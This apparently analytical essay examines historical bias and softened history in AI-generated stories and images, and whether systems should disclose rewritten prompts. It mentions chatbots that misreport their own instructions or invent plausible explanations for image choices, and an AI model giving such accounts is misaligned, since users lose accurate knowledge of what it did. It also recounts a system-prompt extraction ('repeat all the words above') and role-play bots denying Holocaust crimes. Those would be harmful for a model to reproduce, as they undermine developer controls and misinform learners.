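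Readers can also draw conclusions from what a story leaves out, as they do under the theatre's "white-understood" rule. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund found in *We Don't Talk About That* that models writing in Swedish and English often treated dominant identities as the default.

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) is the largest early study of names, and a version appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026. In late 2023 the researchers collected 500,000 stories from five then-current models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. The prompts described everyday American scenes without mentioning race or gender. The researchers estimated characters' race from the first names and self-reported race of 27 million Florida voters. About 75% of the voters named Sarah were white, so each Sarah in a story counted as 0.75 of a white character.

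By this measure, between 71% and 84% of the characters were white, depending on the model and type of scene. The researchers compared this with the US Census figure of about 59%. A fairer baseline is 64%, the white share of the Florida voters, because a model that picked names at random from that list would get that score. White characters were still overrepresented by 7 to 20 percentage points against that baseline.

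The bigger differences appeared when a prompt asked for two characters of unequal standing, such as a star student helping a struggling one. These are counts from the school stories:

| Name | Most common group among voters with the name | One successful student | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White (75%) | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | White (88%) | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
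| Maria | Latino (72%) | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | Latino (87%) | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | Black (73%) | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Amari | Black (86%) | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

Amari is an exception that came from one model, Google's PaLM 2. In a 2025 summary, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. In one of Claude's stories, John tutors Maria in Spanish, although she has just moved from Mexico and Spanish is her first language.

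The prompts probably made this worse by asking for "an American star student" while leaving the struggling student's nationality open, which invites a contrast with a foreigner. The problem is more serious for *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), which searched the same stories for nationality. It found that characters from minoritised nationalities were over fifty times more likely to hold the subordinate role than the dominant one, but the prompt had already made the dominant character American. When the researchers replaced "American" with each of 195 countries in 292,500 new stories from GPT-4.1 Nano, only 172 stories had a character from a country other than the one in the prompt. They still found a bias towards the United States in that small group.

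Newer models also default to stereotypes in open-ended writing. Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, analysed more than 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt gave one fact about a character's identity and left the rest open. Giskard found over 1,500 combinations of traits that appeared more often than expected, though not all are harmful.

All of these studies used requests about the present. In a historical story, a name can also be wrong for its period. For example, the name Jamal would be an anachronism for a Black character in a Mississippi cotton field in 1850, even though the character's race is plausible.

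### A past made polite

A story can also put the right people at the right events but give them present-day opinions. The best-known example is Historical Figures Chat, an app by software engineer Sidhant Chadda that offered conversations with more than 20,000 notable people. In January 2023, users began posting its conversations with leading Nazis.

Heinrich Himmler ran the SS and organised the Holocaust. According to Bunk, a history website, the app's version of him expressed regret when asked about his legacy, saying "my actions went much further than I intended." The real Himmler told SS officers in October 1943 that the extermination of the Jews was a glorious page in their history. The Jerusalem Post describes other conversations in which the bots playing Himmler and propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels denied that the men had taken part in the Holocaust.

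The app's safeguards may have contributed to these answers. Mezha.Media reports that the app had some protection against hate speech and opened each chat with a warning that the character might not be historically accurate. The App Store listed it as suitable for ages nine and up. A general warning about accuracy is unlikely to help much, since similar warnings about historical films didn't stop students from learning the films' errors.

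Most users could tell that the Himmler bot was wrong. A critic in The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* doubted that an AI version of Henry Ford would be honest about his antisemitism. That omission would be harder to notice, because a pupil who knows Ford only as a carmaker would have no reason to suspect it.

Later research suggests that newer models have a different fault. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that showing a modern model examples of period prose was not enough to make it write in period style. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 866 questions built from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930.

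Some questions require the model to write as a particular kind of person. In one, the model must say how much Western education in India owed to the British politician Thomas Macaulay, answering as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu credited Indians, while a British colonial report of 1882 credited Macaulay. A vaguely old-fashioned answer could easily express the report's view instead of Basu's.

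A judging model compared each answer with genuine period passages and weaker alternatives, on a scale where the genuine passages average 90. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 26.0 on the writing tasks. GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, the best result, and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4. When Underwood and colleagues read the answers, they found the models tended to exaggerate whatever departs from today's social norms. Victorian characters said "thee" and "thou" when they shouldn't, and women became excessively pious.

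This result is almost the opposite of a regretful Himmler, but the two aren't directly comparable because *Chronologic* avoids famous authors and its score doesn't separate prejudice from style or knowledge. Nobody seems to have published scores for how well chatbots keep the prejudices of the particular historical people they play. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025) describes a role-play in which the player visits Vienna in June 1936 to find out why the philosopher Moritz Schlick was murdered. This role-play could expose softened history. Part of the Viennese press excused the killing on antisemitic grounds, although Schlick wasn't Jewish, so a version of the city without antisemitism would leave out much of the explanation.

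Training a model only on old texts may not solve the problem. Talkie, a small model trained on text from before 1931, scored 32.9 on the *Chronologic* writing tasks, though its size may partly explain the low score. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that such a model reflects what people wrote and archives preserved, which is different from what "people in 1930" believed. Black tenant farmers in Mississippi, for example, left far fewer published texts than the white editors and judges who described them.

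### Faithful speech and repeated abuse

A chatbot that played Goebbels faithfully would write new antisemitic propaganda for as long as the user kept asking, and some people would use it to produce propaganda. Even for a user with good intentions, the role-play would differ from reading a history book. A Jewish pupil who reads Goebbels's diary sees what he wrote about Jews, but in a chat the chatbot would insult her directly.

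Softening a historical figure's views avoids the abuse but misinforms the pupil. A developer can reduce this conflict by having the character describe what the person believed and did without repeating his insults. The Himmler character could have admitted, without using slurs, that he organised the murder of the Jews and was proud of it.

This doesn't always work, because some offensive speech was politely worded. SS documents used phrases like "special treatment" for killing. A character who used them would be historically accurate and free of slurs, but a pupil who didn't know the code could miss the meaning. The system would need a narrator to explain it, which would somewhat weaken the illusion of talking to a real person.

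### A Mississippi courtroom in 1935

Suppose a user asks a model to "write a scene in a Mississippi courtroom in 1935". The state's constitution allowed only qualified voters to serve on juries, and a poll tax and literacy test kept nearly all Black residents from voting. Women couldn't serve until 1968. According to evidence in a 1947 US Supreme Court case, no Black person had served on a criminal jury in one Mississippi county for at least 30 years.

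The first draft keeps the exclusion:

> The clerk called twelve names, and twelve white men took their seats. Ruth Gaines watched from the balcony, where the sheriff made coloured people sit. Her brother's lawyer stood to object to the jury list. "We've heard that one before," the judge said pleasantly, and asked him to sit down.

The second draft drops it:

> The jurors filed in, six men and six women, Black and white, and wished each other good morning. Ruth Gaines smiled at her brother from the front row. "Take all the time you need," the judge told the jury.

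The third draft changes the cast knowingly. In April 1935 the Supreme Court overturned an Alabama conviction because officials had kept Black people off the juries, and the plot follows from that ruling:

> Nobody could remember a coloured man on that jury. But the judge had read about the Alabama case, and he didn't want Washington overturning one of his. So Isaac Tull, who had paid his poll tax eleven years running, sat at the end of the second row. By evening the bank had called in his loan.

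Something similar did happen in Alabama that November, when Creed Conyer became the first Black man in living memory to sit on a grand jury there.

The four views would judge the drafts roughly as follows:

| View | Keeps the exclusion | Drops the exclusion | Builds the plot on a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The historical record decides | Accept | Reject | Accept if the story shows how exceptional Tull is |
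| Scenes may be cast for representation | Accept | Reject, since race is germane to this jury | Accept |
| Changing faces alone serves neither goal | Accept, especially with Ruth as a full character | Reject | Accept, since the exclusion stays visible |
| The user's request decides | Accept as the likeliest reading | Accept only if the user wants an invented past | Accept if the user wants alternate history |

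Colour-blind casting can't justify the second draft, because prose, like a generated picture, has no actor separate from the character. A general instruction to be inclusive could still produce this draft, since language models became worse at recognising real differences between groups when told to be unbiased.

A model could also write only that "the twelve jurors took their seats". That sentence is accurate, and readers who know the period will picture white men, as most theories of truth in fiction would predict. A pupil who doesn't know the period may picture a modern jury and miss why Ruth's brother has so little chance. Leaving race unstated does no harm for most characters, but here it hides a fact that may decide the trial.

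### What novelists do with offensive language

The first draft uses "coloured", a word of the time, but a white deputy giving evidence might have used something much worse. Mildred D. Taylor, a Black novelist born in Mississippi, faced this problem in *Roll of Thunder, Hear My Cry* (1976), a children's novel about a Black family there in the 1930s. She kept the slurs and later defended the choice, writing, "I refuse to whitewash history." Characters in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird* (1960), which includes a trial in Alabama in 1935, also use slurs, but the lawyer Atticus Finch tells his daughter not to. Some readers still find such language too painful for a classroom, and in 2017 a school district in Biloxi, Mississippi, took Lee's novel out of its lessons after complaints about the language.

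Other writers and editors use fewer slurs or replace them. A 2011 edition of *Huckleberry Finn* changed the n-word to "slave" throughout, which made the book easier to teach but lost the contempt that Mark Twain was satirising.

A scene can convey that contempt with few slurs or none. At a real Mississippi trial in 1934, a deputy admitted whipping a Black defendant to get a confession. When asked how severely, he answered, "Not too much for a negro." A model that followed *Chronologic*'s pattern of exaggeration might have the deputy curse in every sentence, which would be more offensive and probably less accurate.

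These methods work fairly well for a single scene. The model can give the offensive words to a character, use them sparingly and include someone who objects, and the user can edit the result before anyone else reads it. The methods work less well in role-play, where the user can keep provoking the deputy and no author controls how often he repeats himself. A developer could add a narrator or limit the role-play to one cross-examination based on the trial record.

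## Whether the user must be told what was added

A painted roll of a tournament that Henry VIII held in 1511 shows six mounted trumpeters, one of them a Black man whom historians identify as John Blanke, a musician on the royal payroll. Suppose a magazine editor asks an image generator for "trumpeters at the court of Henry VIII" and gets six riders, one of them Black. The picture could well be accurate, but she can't tell from it whether the generator included a Black trumpeter because of the historical record or because of a diversity rule. She may suspect a rule and ask for six white men instead.

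Disclosure means letting the user see what the system added to or changed in the request. People who hold any of the four views could support it, because it doesn't settle who should appear in a picture.

### The case against hidden changes

Users can't correct an addition they don't know about. If the editor knows that the system added "one Black rider" to her request, she can check the detail and decide whether to keep it. Otherwise she has to guess where it came from, and may keep rewording a request that wasn't the problem. The participants in Jahani and colleagues' copying experiment were in that position, because nobody had told them about the rewriting that made their pictures worse.

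Users can also mistake a hidden choice for a fact. Someone who knows little about Tudor England may assume that the system drew what the evidence supports. If she then publishes the picture, her readers will hold her responsible for a choice she didn't know the system had made.

These objections apply to an accuracy rule as much as to a diversity rule. If a developer secretly told its system to show only people whom historians can document, a novelist writing an alternate history would keep getting the real Tudor court, without knowing why or how to change it.

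Hiding what was added makes people doubt accurate pictures as well. After users tricked DALL·E 2 into revealing its hidden keywords, anyone who saw an unexpected face had some reason to suspect that hidden keywords had produced it. Even Executive Order 14319, which opposes diversity instructions, makes an exception for judgments that are readily accessible to the user.

When OpenAI launched DALL·E 3, it acknowledged that automatic changes "may alter the meaning of the prompt", could carry their own biases and might not match what a particular user wants.

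### The "EQUAL probability" rule

*How ChatGPT has Been Prompted to Respect Safety, Fairness, and Copyright* (Conitzer and Leben, 2024) gives the best account of what such hidden instructions contained. In December 2023 Derek Leben asked ChatGPT to repeat all the words above his message, and it printed its system prompt. Rule 8, on pictures of people, required the model to state each person's descent and gender, and to avoid giving everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. It also required the model to use all possible descents "with EQUAL probability", and listed six examples: Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White.

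Two of the six labels on that list are for white people, so a model that chose evenly among them would describe one person in three as white. If it chose separately for each of five German soldiers in 1943, all five would be white in only (1/3)⁵ of the pictures, or one in 243. The same rule also called for choices "grounded in reality", which could have led the model to make more of the soldiers white, but the lines that Conitzer and Leben quote contain no exception for historical scenes.

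A month later, Vincent Conitzer found that the rule was gone. He asked for pictures of "a bunch of" basketball players and "a bunch of" scientists hanging out, and he and Leben describe the effect of the removal as obvious. They could not be sure why OpenAI had removed the rule. By mid-February, the instructions they obtained were mostly about copyright and public figures. An ordinary user would have seen the people in her pictures change between December and January without explanation.

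A chatbot can misreport its own instructions, so the printed text alone would be weak evidence, but the change in the pictures makes the account more credible. That spring, however, Baum and Villasenor saw DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts describe a group of rich people as a "diverse group", even though the December rule had banned the word "diverse". Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had written a new instruction or the language model added the word without one.

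Conitzer and Leben think some such instructions are necessary, though they consider the argument that having none would make the flaws in the training data plain to everyone. They mostly favour openness about the instructions, because outsiders can find faults in rules they can read. Openness also lets companies show each other that they are taking precautions, which makes it less tempting to drop those precautions in order to compete.

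### The case against constant notice

The picture of the trumpeters also contains horses, banners, boots and weather, none of which the editor described. Every generated picture has thousands of details that the user didn't describe. A complete list of them would be so long that a user would miss the one line about race.

People also ignore notices. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for an invented social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child, and 98% missed the clause. A standard warning under every picture would probably be ignored too. In the experiment with historical films, a general warning about errors had no effect, but a specific one did.

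Publishing a system's full instructions can help people misuse it. Conitzer and Leben accept this for rules against things like planning crimes, because people who know a rule's exact wording may find the rule easier to get around. The argument is much weaker for a rule about who appears in a picture. Someone who learns that a model varies the ancestry of scientists can't do much harm with that knowledge, so a developer could publish that rule and keep the rest private.

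The other two objections are good reasons to disclose only some additions. A detail is worth disclosing if viewers are likely to take it as fact and would care if it were wrong. This is often true of the race of the king's musicians but rarely of the colour of a horse.

### What users and developers can see

ChatGPT users could once read the text sent to DALL·E 3. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Has DALLE's prompt text disappeared from results*, one user recalled the prompt appearing to the right of the picture, and another pointed out it was now behind an "(i)" icon. A later complaint, *Great job you broke it again*, mentions a "view prompt" control.

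AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* reports a different experience. DALL·E rewrote a German request for a picture of Hannah Neumann, a politician, giving a speech. It replaced her name with "a blonde female politician", adding a hair colour. AlgorithmWatch could read the new text through the developer interface but reports that the regular interface didn't show it. The testers may have used a different product from the forum users, or the same one at another time.

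OpenAI gave developers the rewritten prompt with each DALL·E 3 picture, in a field called `revised_prompt`. Microsoft, which offered the same model through its Azure cloud service, told its customers that prompts were always rewritten and that the same prompt could be rewritten differently each time. A user therefore can't rely on the text returned with one picture to learn what was added to another.

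OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set 12 May 2026 as the date for withdrawing DALL·E 2 and 3 from the developer interface. The revised prompt field still exists when a chat model passes a request to one of the newer image models. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide gives the example of a request for a grey tabby cat hugging "an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt specifies that the otter wears the scarf, and adds that the animals are cute and the style heartwarming.

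The chat model added a mood that nobody asked for, even to this simple request. A developer can read this and correct it, but the app's users see it only if the developer shows them. For requests sent directly to an image model, OpenAI documents the field only for DALL·E 3, so developers who use the current models that way don't get it.

ChatGPT's own users get less information about what was added. OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT*, the help page for the current version, covers editing, templates, sketches and sharing, but doesn't mention a way to read the rewritten prompt. Users can share the prompt behind a picture, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes it only as "the prompt that got you there", which could mean the user's own words or the rewritten ones. A poster in the forum thread *Collection of GPT-image-generator 2.0 issues, bugs, and work-around tips* suggested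 looking for the rewritten version in the session history or the model's reasoning output. OpenAI reports that people make more than 3 billion pictures a week with its image tools, and few of them are likely to check either place.

Google Cloud lets developers switch off its prompt rewriter but warns that image quality may suffer. When the rewriter is on, Google Cloud doesn't return the rewritten text for prompts over a 30-word limit. This hides the changes from the people most likely to care about them, such as a historian who has written a 40-word description of Tudor livery.

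In the consumer Gemini app, the additions can also come from what Google knows about the user. The Tech Outlook's *Google introduces a new personalised image creation experience in the Gemini app* (2026) describes a feature that uses a person's known preferences from the start, so they need to explain less. But the user may not realise which preference shaped a picture. Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* advises people to use discretion before they rely on or publish the results. The transparency features Google has promoted for the app mostly concern whether a picture is AI-made.

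### Choices that never appear in the text

Showing users the rewritten prompt would not reveal what the image model adds. In Baum and Villasenor's "successful person" test for Brookings, a user who read all 20 rewritten prompts would have found nothing to correct, because the image model introduced the young white men in the pictures.

Describing one person in a prompt can also change how another looks. OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 with a prompt about a woman playing the violin beside a man with a guitar. When the prompt described the man as Asian, the woman tended to look Asian too, but describing him as African had no such effect on her. Neither version specified the woman's race, so reading the prompt wouldn't have explained the difference.

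Newer systems make choices at more stages. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* describes a model that searches the web before it generates an image. Such a model could include John Blanke because of a page it found, and the rewritten prompt might never mention him.

If the user asks the chatbot why one trumpeter is Black, the answer may be wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible reason without any record of what happened inside the image model. Popular AI also warns that neither a bad picture nor a chatbot's explanation is enough to reveal the cause.

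A more reliable method would start from the finished picture:

1. A model that reads images lists the visible traits of the people shown.
2. The system removes the traits that the user asked for.
3. It checks which of the remaining traits appear in the rewritten prompt, and attributes the others to the image model.
4. It tells the user about any that matter for the period.

This would have caught the successful young white men. It would also repeat the mistakes software makes when sorting faces by race. A cautious system would therefore describe what is visible ("one rider has dark skin") and let the user choose the label.

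### What provenance marks record

A provenance mark shows where a file came from. The two main kinds are C2PA metadata, a record attached to the file under a shared industry standard, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind and embedded in the image itself. OpenAI uses both for ChatGPT Images 2.5. Google also uses both, and its *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* describes adding C2PA metadata to images from Nano Banana Pro.

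These marks can help keep a convincing generated picture of 1943 from passing for a photograph, but they don't show why the people in it look as they do. An image of the trumpeters would carry the same marks whether Blanke's face came from the tournament roll, a diversity rule or chance. The C2PA format could in principle also hold the rewritten prompt, but OpenAI and Google present the marks only as evidence of AI origin.

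The marks are also getting harder to notice. In August 2026 Google made Gemini's visible watermark optional except where the law requires it. TechRadar points out that this puts Gemini on a par with ChatGPT. Viewers can find the invisible marks only if they suspect a picture and check it, for example by uploading it to Gemini.

A viewer who knows that a picture is AI-made may still learn the wrong thing from it, since crediting the pictures to AI made no significant difference in AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments.

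### Programmes, opening titles and author's notes

Theatres and film-makers have long told audiences about invented history. A theatre programme lists each character beside the actor's name, so everyone knows that the face on stage belongs to the actor. Films and television dramas often use an opening title. *Queen Charlotte* (2023), a prequel to *Bridgerton* about the Black queen, opens with a narrator who tells viewers that "it is not a history lesson" and that the liberties are intentional. This takes a few seconds and makes the convention clear, but it doesn't identify which parts are invented.

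Historical novelists have more space to explain what they added, but some give only general guidance. In her note to *A Place of Greater Safety*, Hilary Mantel told readers that "anything that seems particularly unlikely is probably true". Other novelists list each change.

Arthur Miller included a list of this kind in the published text of *The Crucible* (1953), his play about the Salem witch trials of 1692. In an opening note on the play's historical accuracy, he explained that he had merged several people into one, reduced the number of girls who made accusations, raised Abigail Williams's age and used two judges to represent several. The real Abigail was 11 or 12, and Miller made her 17 so that she could have had an affair with John Proctor. A reader who knows this won't cite the affair as a cause of the trials.

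But the note leaves out a change of race. Miller's stage directions describe Tituba, the enslaved woman accused of witchcraft, as a "Negro slave", while the court papers of 1692 call her an Indian. Writers had been turning her into an African woman since the nineteenth century, so Miller may not have known that he was departing from the record.

An image system could easily make the same omission. It can list only the departures it can detect, and if its training pictures show Tituba as African, it may treat that as fact. The system therefore needs the same historical knowledge to write a good note as it does to make a picture accurate.

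Adding a note is easy in text. If a language model puts one Black juror in a courtroom scene set in Mississippi in 1935, it can add a sentence explaining how rare that would have been. But the note is lost if the user copies only the story.

### Five designs for one request

For the editor's trumpeters, disclosure could take at least five forms.

| Design | What the editor would see | What she could correct | Main cost |
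|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | A web page explaining how the developer fills gaps in historical requests | Nothing directly, though she would know what to specify | Almost none per picture |
| Visible rewrite | "Six mounted trumpeters in royal livery, five white and one Black", behind a button | Anything in the text | One click and some reading |
| One-line note | "One trumpeter is Black because a roll from 1511 shows John Blanke" | The choice most likely to matter | The system must recognise when a note is needed |
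| Editable fields | Boxes for the date, the number of riders, the people and their dress | Every listed detail | Her time, and a more crowded screen |
| Labelled versions | "As in the 1511 roll" beside "free casting" | The overall approach | More computing, and labels that must be right |

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing these designs. The closest user study, by Ding and colleagues, concerns the first. They showed some participants composite portraits of the people that Stable Diffusion XL draws for different prompts, and showed others a table of the model's gender and skin tone statistics. The study tested ways to explain a model's defaults to the public, so we can't tell from it whether a notice would help the editor fix a particular picture.

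A published policy is useful even if most users never read it, because researchers and journalists can hold the developer to it. Publishing the rule would also have let people notice when OpenAI dropped it in January 2024.

Showing users the rewritten prompt is the easiest form of disclosure to add when the system already produces one. Venice, a company that sells access to AI models, rewrites a prompt only if the developer asks, then returns the final text with the picture. The text is in a technical header that an ordinary user would never see, but an app could show it when the user clicks a button. OpenAI's chat product used to do roughly that, so it is hard to argue that this is too burdensome.

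A one-line note has the best indirect support, since specific warnings worked for historical films. Its weakness is false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests for people need a historical note, and the system correctly classifies 97% of each group. It will show 97 useful notes and 297 needless ones. With about three in four notes needless, people may learn to skip them. A developer could limit the notes to cases where the system has found a source or knowingly departed from one. This would miss some cases, so the absence of a note would not be a guarantee.

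Editable fields give the user the most control, and ChatGPT's templates already come close by asking follow-up questions about details such as visual style. The fields suit someone designing a book cover better than someone who wants a quick picture. They also make it easy to replace accurate details with wrong ones. If the field for people shows only "five white, one Black", the user may well change it to six white men, so the field should also show the source for those numbers.

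Labelled versions are practical now that ChatGPT Images 2.0 can produce up to eight pictures from one request. They work best when the editor hasn't decided whether she wants a reconstruction or a free interpretation, because she can compare them. For everyday use, a published policy and a button that shows the rewritten prompt would add almost no burden. A short note could also appear when the system has made a deliberate choice about how to depict the past, so that the editor would know about John Blanke before she asked for him to be removed.
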